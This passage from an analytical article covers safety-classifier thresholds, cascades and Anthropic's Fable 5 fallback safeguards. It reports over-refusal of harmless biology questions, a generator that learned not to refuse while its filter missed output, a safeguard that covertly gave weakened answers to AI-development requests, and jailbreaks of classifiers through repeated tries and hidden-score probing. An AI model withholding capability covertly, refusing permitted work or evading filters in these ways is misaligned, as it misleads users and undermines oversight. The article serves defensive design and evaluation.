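| 3 | 1,350 | 40,000 | 41,350 |
| 2 or 3 at random, equally often | 12,050 | 20,000 | 32,050 |

Under the random threshold, a request just below 2 always gets a partial answer, worth 1 to the attacker. A request just below 3 gets a full answer half the time, also worth 1 on average. If the operator uses the threshold of 2 slightly more than half the time, attackers do better with the request just below 2. The random threshold then limits them as much as a fixed threshold of 2 does, with about half the false alarms. Its total loss is 11% lower than that of the best fixed threshold.

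A defender who chooses thresholds at random can let attackers know the probability of each one, as long as they can't predict which will apply to a particular request. Lisý and colleagues compared random and fixed thresholds using the measured error rates of a real network intrusion detection system. When the defender announced the probabilities first, randomising reduced the expected loss by an average of 15% (range 5% to 20%) relative to the best fixed threshold. When both sides chose at the same time, the average reduction was 9%. Lisý and colleagues calculated these reductions for assumed losses and perfectly rational attackers.

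The strict threshold can also flag most harmless activity. In one of their examples, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged almost 80% of it. A network analyst can dismiss a false alarm without the user noticing, but a chatbot user would get a refusal for a question the system had answered the day before.

The calculations of Lisý and colleagues cover a single encounter, and repeated tries remove the advantage of mixing thresholds. Suppose the system draws a new threshold for every request and attackers can resubmit a blocked request without penalty. With five tries, the request just below 3 has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers then prefer it, and the total cost rises to about 50,800, which is higher than for any fixed threshold in the table. To make the partial answer more attractive again, the operator would have to use the threshold of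 2 about 87% of the time, at a total cost of about 40,000. Even with only two tries, mixing these thresholds has a slightly higher total cost than using the best fixed one.

The operator could draw the threshold once per account instead of once per request, so that resubmitting changes nothing. But this would leave some harmless users with the strict threshold permanently, and an attacker with several accounts would still get several draws.

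### Repeated attempts

Repetition also weakens a fixed threshold, because an attacker can try many versions of a request and needs only one to get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attempt that succeeds 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

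| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts aren't independent. An identical request gets the same result every time from a classifier with a fixed threshold, and similar versions tend to fail together, so repetition is less effective than it appears in the table. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than in the table.

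When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, cutting the number of attempts to a tenth helps about as much as cutting p to a tenth. In the worked example, lowering the threshold enough to cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 18%. Limiting an attacker to 10 attempts instead of 100 gives nearly the same protection without blocking any more harmless requests, if the attacker can't get around the limit with new accounts.

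### Penalties for blocked attempts

Suspending accounts limits attempts and also makes each one risky. Suppose that success is worth v to an attacker and a blocked attempt costs P, for example through the loss of a paid account. The attempt has a positive expected value only if

p × v > (1 − p) × P.

If 1% of attempts succeed, a penalty slightly above 1% of v, the attacker's gain from a success, is enough to deter a rational attacker, but if half succeed, the penalty has to exceed v. A penalty therefore works best alongside a classifier that already blocks most attempts.

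Penalizing blocked requests also reduces the need for a strict threshold. If the penalty in the two-threshold example equals the value of a partial answer to the attacker, the operator needs the threshold of 2 only a third of the time, and the total cost falls from 32,050 to about 28,500. Lisý and colleagues found the same pattern. When they set the penalty at half the attacker's largest possible reward, the attacker gave up if the defender used the strict threshold often enough. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) likewise treats the risk of an audit as a tool that research on strategic classification has neglected.

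Account penalties can also affect harmless users. Suppose an operator suspends anyone with three blocked requests in a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, a harmless user who sends 20 requests a day has about a one in a million chance of suspension each day. But false alarms are more common for some users. A network administrator who also sends 20 requests a day, but on topics where the system blocks 10% of harmless requests, has about a one in three chance. Before suspending an account, the operator should check what its requests were about or have a person review them. Penalties also do little against someone who can replace a lost account cheaply.

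### Hidden scores

An attacker who can see the classifier's score learns from a blocked attempt whether the latest change brought the request closer to the threshold. If the system shows only whether it blocked the request, most failed attempts reveal much less, so the attacker needs more attempts and a limit on them is more effective.

But hiding scores also makes things harder for legitimate users. In the worked example, a nurse whose question scores 3.1 against a threshold of 3.09 needs to change it only slightly. Without the score, she can't tell this near miss from a request that the system would block in any wording, so she may give up. Outside researchers also can't check whether the scores are calibrated or whether some groups of users are usually close to the threshold.

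Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. They add that transparency is desirable and that regulation sometimes requires it. An operator can hide the score and still tell users that the system blocked their request. This is different from hiding the safeguard altogether, a practice that Anthropic has moved away from. Hiding the score helps slow attackers down, but the operator should choose a threshold that would still be acceptable if attackers learned it.

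### When the model adapts to its own filter

The threshold can affect a model's behaviour even without a malicious user. Developers often train a language model to produce fewer answers that its output classifier would block. Ball and Haupt (2026) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this pushes answers towards the threshold. If the training reward depends only on whether an answer passes, an answer scoring just below the threshold gets the full reward, and lowering its score further adds nothing. Answers then collect near the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable, which leads to both misses and false alarms.

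They also prove that no score is worse for the system as a whole than one at the threshold. The proof assumes that the operator has chosen the best threshold and that a higher score never makes showing an answer better or blocking it worse. At the best threshold, showing an answer and blocking it are equally good. Showing it is at least as good at any lower score, and blocking it is at least as good at any higher score.

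Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generator by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a separate model's rating of how useful the answer is and t is the classifier's probability that the answer is unsafe. The second part is the distance from a threshold of 0.5. They trained four generators, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one Gemma 2 model, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. The 7,880 training prompts included 4,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions.

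GPT-4.1 then rated the complete systems, including the filter, for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer got the lowest score on both scales.

| Generator | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
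| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four generators. Helpfulness rose significantly for only two, the smallest Qwen model and Gemma. It fell for the largest model, but the decline was not statistically significant. The three larger generators also became less helpful on plainly harmful questions, which is less of a concern because a good answer to such a question is often a refusal.

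These results don't show how much of the gain came from staying away from the threshold, because the reward also included usefulness. When Ball and Haupt compared Boundary Guidance with training on the usefulness rating alone, the results were mixed. Gemma's harmfulness was 0.04 with Boundary Guidance and 0.11 with the usefulness rating alone, but the 7-billion-parameter model did about the same with either method. With Boundary Guidance, the smallest model was less helpful and slightly more harmful, and the largest was less helpful and not significantly safer.

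Training only on the distance from the threshold worked well for the three larger generators when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The largest scored 2.80 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmfulness, but the smallest model's helpfulness fell to 1.40. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all four generators less harmful than before training, but only the largest more helpful. Each result comes from a single training run. Ball and Haupt did not train a generator merely to avoid the filter, so the drift towards the threshold is plausible, but their experiments did not measure it.

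A generator can also move away from the threshold by making harmful answers more blatant, which helps only if the filter catches them. Ball and Haupt tested a reward for doing this when the classifier rated the prompt as unsafe. Harmfulness rose for three of the four generators, and helpfulness fell for all four. The generators learned not to refuse, and the filter missed some of what they then wrote. For the largest model, the filter blocked 305 answers, up from 33.

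The original version of Boundary Guidance moved scores away from the middle of the range. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, the share of the smallest model's answers scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%, and for the other three models it reached 97% to 100%. A buffer on an output classifier could therefore affect far fewer answers. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would change the decision on at most about 3% of these answers, compared with up to 20% for the smallest model before training.

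## Escalation and fallback as ways to afford a strict threshold

A buffer is disruptive mainly because each flag has so far led to a refusal. An operator can choose a milder response to a flag. The system can escalate the request to a more accurate classifier or a person for a second decision, or fall back to a less capable model for the answer.

### What a milder consequence is worth

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request. The cost rule then puts the threshold in the worked example at 2.58. If getting a weaker model's answer is only a tenth as bad for a harmless user as getting a refusal, a miss becomes 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best threshold falls to 2.00.

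| Loss from a false alarm, in refusals | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Total cost per million requests, in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal) | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 12,700 |
| 0.1 (noticeably weaker answer) | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4,550 |
| 0.01 (nearly as good an answer) | 1.42 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 1,270 |

The system flags 15 times as many harmless requests in the last row as in the first, but harmless users lose less overall. The threshold is also 0.58 below the learned boundary, so ordinary traffic alone now justifies a buffer.

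The table assumes that the fallback model gives no help with harmful requests. If some harm C_left remains after a fallback, a flag prevents only C_miss − C_left, and the system should flag a request when

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss − C_left).

If half the harm remains after fallback, the threshold in the middle row rises from 2.00 to 2.17. If the fallback model is as dangerous as the main one, flagging a request prevents no harm. The operator therefore needs a fallback model that is much weaker at the dangerous tasks and nearly as good at everything else. Such a model is hard to find when the dangerous tasks and the harmless ones draw on the same knowledge.

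### A two-stage cascade

A cascade runs one classifier on every request and a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute, only on the requests that the first flags. The system refuses a request only if the second classifier flags it too.

Suppose the first stage is the classifier from the worked example, with its threshold lowered to 1.28. It flags 10% of harmless requests, far too many to refuse, and misses 0.33% of harmful ones. The second stage is a better classifier, with an average score of 0 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones. Used alone at a threshold of 3.09, it flags 0.1% of harmless requests and misses 2.8% of harmful ones.

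In a million requests, the first stage passes on about 100,000 harmless requests and nearly all of the 100 harmful ones. Harmful requests therefore make up about one in 1,000 of the requests the second stage receives, compared with one in 10,000 of all traffic. If the two stages err independently, the second stage refuses 0.1% of those 100,000 harmless requests, or 0.01% of all harmless traffic. An operator willing to refuse 0.1% of all harmless traffic can therefore lower the second threshold to 2.33.

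| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Missed when an attack lowers every score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone, threshold 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% | 54% |
| Better classifier alone, threshold 3.09 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cascade, thresholds 1.28 and 3.09 | 0.01% | 3.1% | 22% |
| Cascade, thresholds 1.28 and 2.33 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 8.8% |

The cascade's gain over the better classifier alone depends on the two classifiers making independent errors. If the first stage flagged every harmless request that the second stage would flag, the cascade in the last row would refuse 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%. Real classifiers fall between independence and complete overlap, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole system.

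An attacker has to get past only one of the two stages, because a request that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. If an attack can lower the first stage's scores by 2, the cascade misses at least 24% of harmful requests, however good the second stage is. The first stage therefore needs a wider buffer than the second. Even then, a request is not escalated if the attack makes the first stage classify it as harmless with high confidence, and confidence can be as high for decisions an attack has reversed as for correct ones.

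If the first stage uses a third as much computation per request as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the second stage on every request.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from a set of written rules, or constitution. The first version (Sharma et al., 2025) paired an input classifier with an output classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%, which limited its use.

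Cunningham and colleagues built the successor in steps, and the step after the exchange classifier was a two-stage cascade. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if used alone, and the first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3.

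The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

The probe therefore also contributes to the second decision. This helps because the probe and the separate classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so their errors overlap less. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

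| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The cascade clearly saves computation, but most of the fall in false alarms from 0.38% to 0.05% must have come from something else, such as better classifiers, different thresholds or different traffic, because the team's own rebuilt pair of input and output classifiers refused only 0.073%.

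The evidence on robustness is even weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable per query as the input-output pair, testers would still have about a 15% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats the queries as independent, when each tester's queries resemble one another. The testers did spend an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

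According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage cascade with universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A count of what bounty testers find is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger opponent could do, including against the final system.

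Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI as well. A fast classifier first determines whether content relates to a topic such as biology, and only content that does goes to a second classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter escalates more harmless biology questions than that, but an attacker has to disguise the subject itself to avoid it. Kramár and colleagues describe Google DeepMind probes for cyber misuse that also use little enough compute to run on every request.

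### Claude Fable 5 and the choice of a broad block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that relied on fallback. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to vetted partners. The launch announcement lists classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

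The company deliberately made the classifiers stricter than it considered ideal. In biology, it blocked almost everything, more by writing a buffer into the rules than by moving a threshold. Daniel Ziegler had suggested the same kind of buffer for Redwood's filter.

One reason Anthropic gave in its announcement is that people who could profit from cyberattacks have a strong motive to look for ways around the safeguards. Another is that, in biology, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an exercise in which biologists worked with language-model experts and Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Six teams is a small sample, but the result suggests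 that the model can substitute for some scarce expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than those for earlier models.

It is also hard to separate good uses from bad ones in this field. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic snake venom. Anthropic says the alternative to a broad block was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

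The fallbacks heavily affected some users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a fallback the day after launch, though the same question later got a normal answer. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology triggered the safeguards, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Silicon Canals objected that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without falling back to a weaker one. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

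*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model. The fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, so scores there measured the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

### How often the safeguards acted

Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers that differ by a factor of 100 or more, and they measure different things.

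| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the weapons classifiers flagged for refusal in a trial in December 2025 |
| Less than 5% | Fable 5 sessions in which the safeguards acted at least once, across all the topics with a fallback, in early data from June 2026 |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected a separate, hidden safeguard on AI development to affect |

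A session can contain many queries, which explains part of the gap between the first two. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 20 queries would have a 1% chance of at least one flag, and it would take about 100 queries to reach 5%. Typical sessions are probably shorter than that, so Fable 5's classifiers most likely also flagged a larger share of queries, as expected from their much broader scope.

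The complaints from biologists are consistent with the figure of less than 5%. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one of them fell back, the total could still be under 5%. An average over all users is a poor measure of a safeguard whose false alarms are concentrated in one profession.

### What a fallback costs the user

A false alarm does more harm in some settings than in others. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model automatically answers flagged requests. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, and *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns them to request the fallback on every call. If a program omits that request, all the false alarms from a strict threshold end in refusals.

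One flag can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even after that, the flagged message may trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user did not write can cause a fallback. A user near the beginning of a long project may lose far more than the hundredth or tenth of a refusal given in the table at the start.

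At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any output, and it gave a discount on the switch to Opus 4.8. By September 2026, to disrupt coordinated attacks, it was charging for such blocked requests in biology, distillation and AI development. This is a small version of the penalty for blocked attempts, applied where the company says its false-positive rates are lowest, so the fewest harmless users will pay it. A few cents per request will not deter a determined attacker, but the charges add up over the many thousands of attempts an automated search might need.

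### The hidden safeguard

Under a fourth safeguard, when Fable 5 detected requests about developing frontier language models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

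Objections came quickly, some from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the imbalance of power. Understanding AI adds that academics could not benchmark a model whose capabilities might be secretly limited.

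Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, apologized and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which had let it launch quickly with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

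The explanation fits the reason an operator needs a wide buffer, which is that attackers respond to what the system blocks. They find it harder to respond to a block they cannot see. When the safeguard became visible, Anthropic told Goldman that users might experience more false positives for a while. But hiding a safeguard makes each false alarm much worse, because a user who doesn't know about the fallback may rely on a weakened answer instead of rewording the request or using another product. Secrecy also harms users whom the classifier never flagged, since they cannot rule out that it flagged them.

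### The biology revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier's new rules describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they study biology or ask about symptoms or lab results. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

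Anthropic says the region it still blocks includes a safety margin of content that is very likely harmless but close to content that is not. The update narrowed this margin, but according to the company, some false positives will inevitably remain inside it, where the classifier flags a request that carries very little risk. Anthropic defines the margin by content and does not give its width in classifier scores.

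The 85% figure doesn't measure how much protection the update preserved. In the worked example, an operator could cut false alarms by 85% by only raising the threshold from 1 to 1.98, but the miss rate would rise about 16-fold, from 0.13% to 2.2%. If retraining also raised the average harmful score from 4 to 4.98, the same new threshold would keep the miss rate at 0.13%. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless from dual-use requests, and says it checked that the classifier would still generally flag harmful ones. This suggests the second explanation, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either classifier, with or without an attack.

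Cybersecurity filters, by contrast, became stricter for a time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days of launch. Anthropic then temporarily suspended the model, and AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* links the suspension to US export controls. It reports that Fable 5 returned with stricter filters for coding and cybersecurity, which could also flag ordinary debugging. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, still listed extra safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity.

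### Trusted access

Fallback does little for a virologist, who needs the strong model for the questions that the classifier flags. Trusted access handles such cases by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards to selected defenders of critical software, and has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company also considers a range of trust signals from accounts.

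The cost rule supports a laxer threshold for vetted users. Suppose vetting lowers the share of harmful requests from one in 10,000 to one in a million. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the worked example rises from 2.00 to 3.15, and the false-alarm rate falls from 2.3% to 0.08%.

The case for lifting the safeguard altogether is stronger for specialists, because their harmless requests look more dangerous to the classifier. If a virologist's harmless requests have an average score of 2 instead of 0, a threshold of 2.00 flags half of them. After vetting, the best threshold for this group is 5.3, but the classifier would then catch only about 10% of harmful requests. A classifier that weak is hardly worth running and won't catch vetting mistakes, so the operator has to rely on accurate vetting, monitoring and security against stolen accounts.

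Trusted access also makes a buffer for everyone else easier to justify, because the vetted specialists are among those it would have hindered most. But vetting takes time and favors people at established organizations. An independent researcher or a student with a legitimate question about toxicology may have no practical way to qualify.

### Checks before release

Shadow deployment runs a new classifier on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. It gives a much better estimate of the refusal rate than a public data set. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.038% of production traffic. People still have to review a sample of the flags, since some will be correct, and a sample of unflagged requests to look for misses. Attackers will not yet have adapted to the new classifier, because it has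 not blocked them.

The operator should break down false alarms by profession and language before trusting an average. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% could come entirely from a group that sends 0.1% of all requests and has half of them blocked. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of WildChat. Testing against a 1% limit requires at least 299 cases for each group. These cases are much easier to collect than harmful ones because nurses, security engineers and speakers of each major language can write harmless requests.

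Next, testers should attack the whole system, including the fallback, at the threshold the operator plans to use. Anthropic ran some of its cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, and the classifiers stopped it from making any progress. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, and the results leave out the help of the fallback model, which gives users of the product roughly the capability of Opus 4.8 on flagged tasks.

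Anthropic's other tests did include attacks. An external bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If testers find such attacks at a constant rate, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one every 330 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period. The bypass that Schneier on Security reported does not necessarily contradict these results, since an attack can work on some requests without being universal. But it is still worth including expert testers outside the bounty and giving them enough time. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them widely.

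### When to reset the threshold

The operator has to keep measuring errors after release. Anthropic stores traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, both to find attacks that spread across many requests and to identify false positives. Users can report wrongful blocks, but not all of them will, and people who benefit from a miss won't report it.

Several signs call for a new threshold:

- The share of flagged requests changes sharply, either overall or in one language, profession or product.
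- Requests start to collect just below the threshold, as they would if people were adjusting them to pass.
- Testers or outsiders find an attack that moves scores farther than the buffer allows.
- Reviewers overturn a growing share of the flags.

A change of model is also a reason to recalibrate, even if the traffic looks the same. A probe's scores may mean something different after the main model is upgraded. A miss also does more harm when the main model is more capable. Opus 5 had no fallback for biology questions, but Anthropic added biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's when it released the more capable Opus 5.5. If the fallback model is more capable, harmless users lose less from a false alarm, which favors a stricter threshold, but a harmful request that the system catches may also get more help from it.

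The operator then needs fresh test cases, including attacks aimed at the current system. The attacks that prompted the change are useful for training, but choosing a threshold to stop only those attacks would repeat the mistake of calibrating on one attack family.
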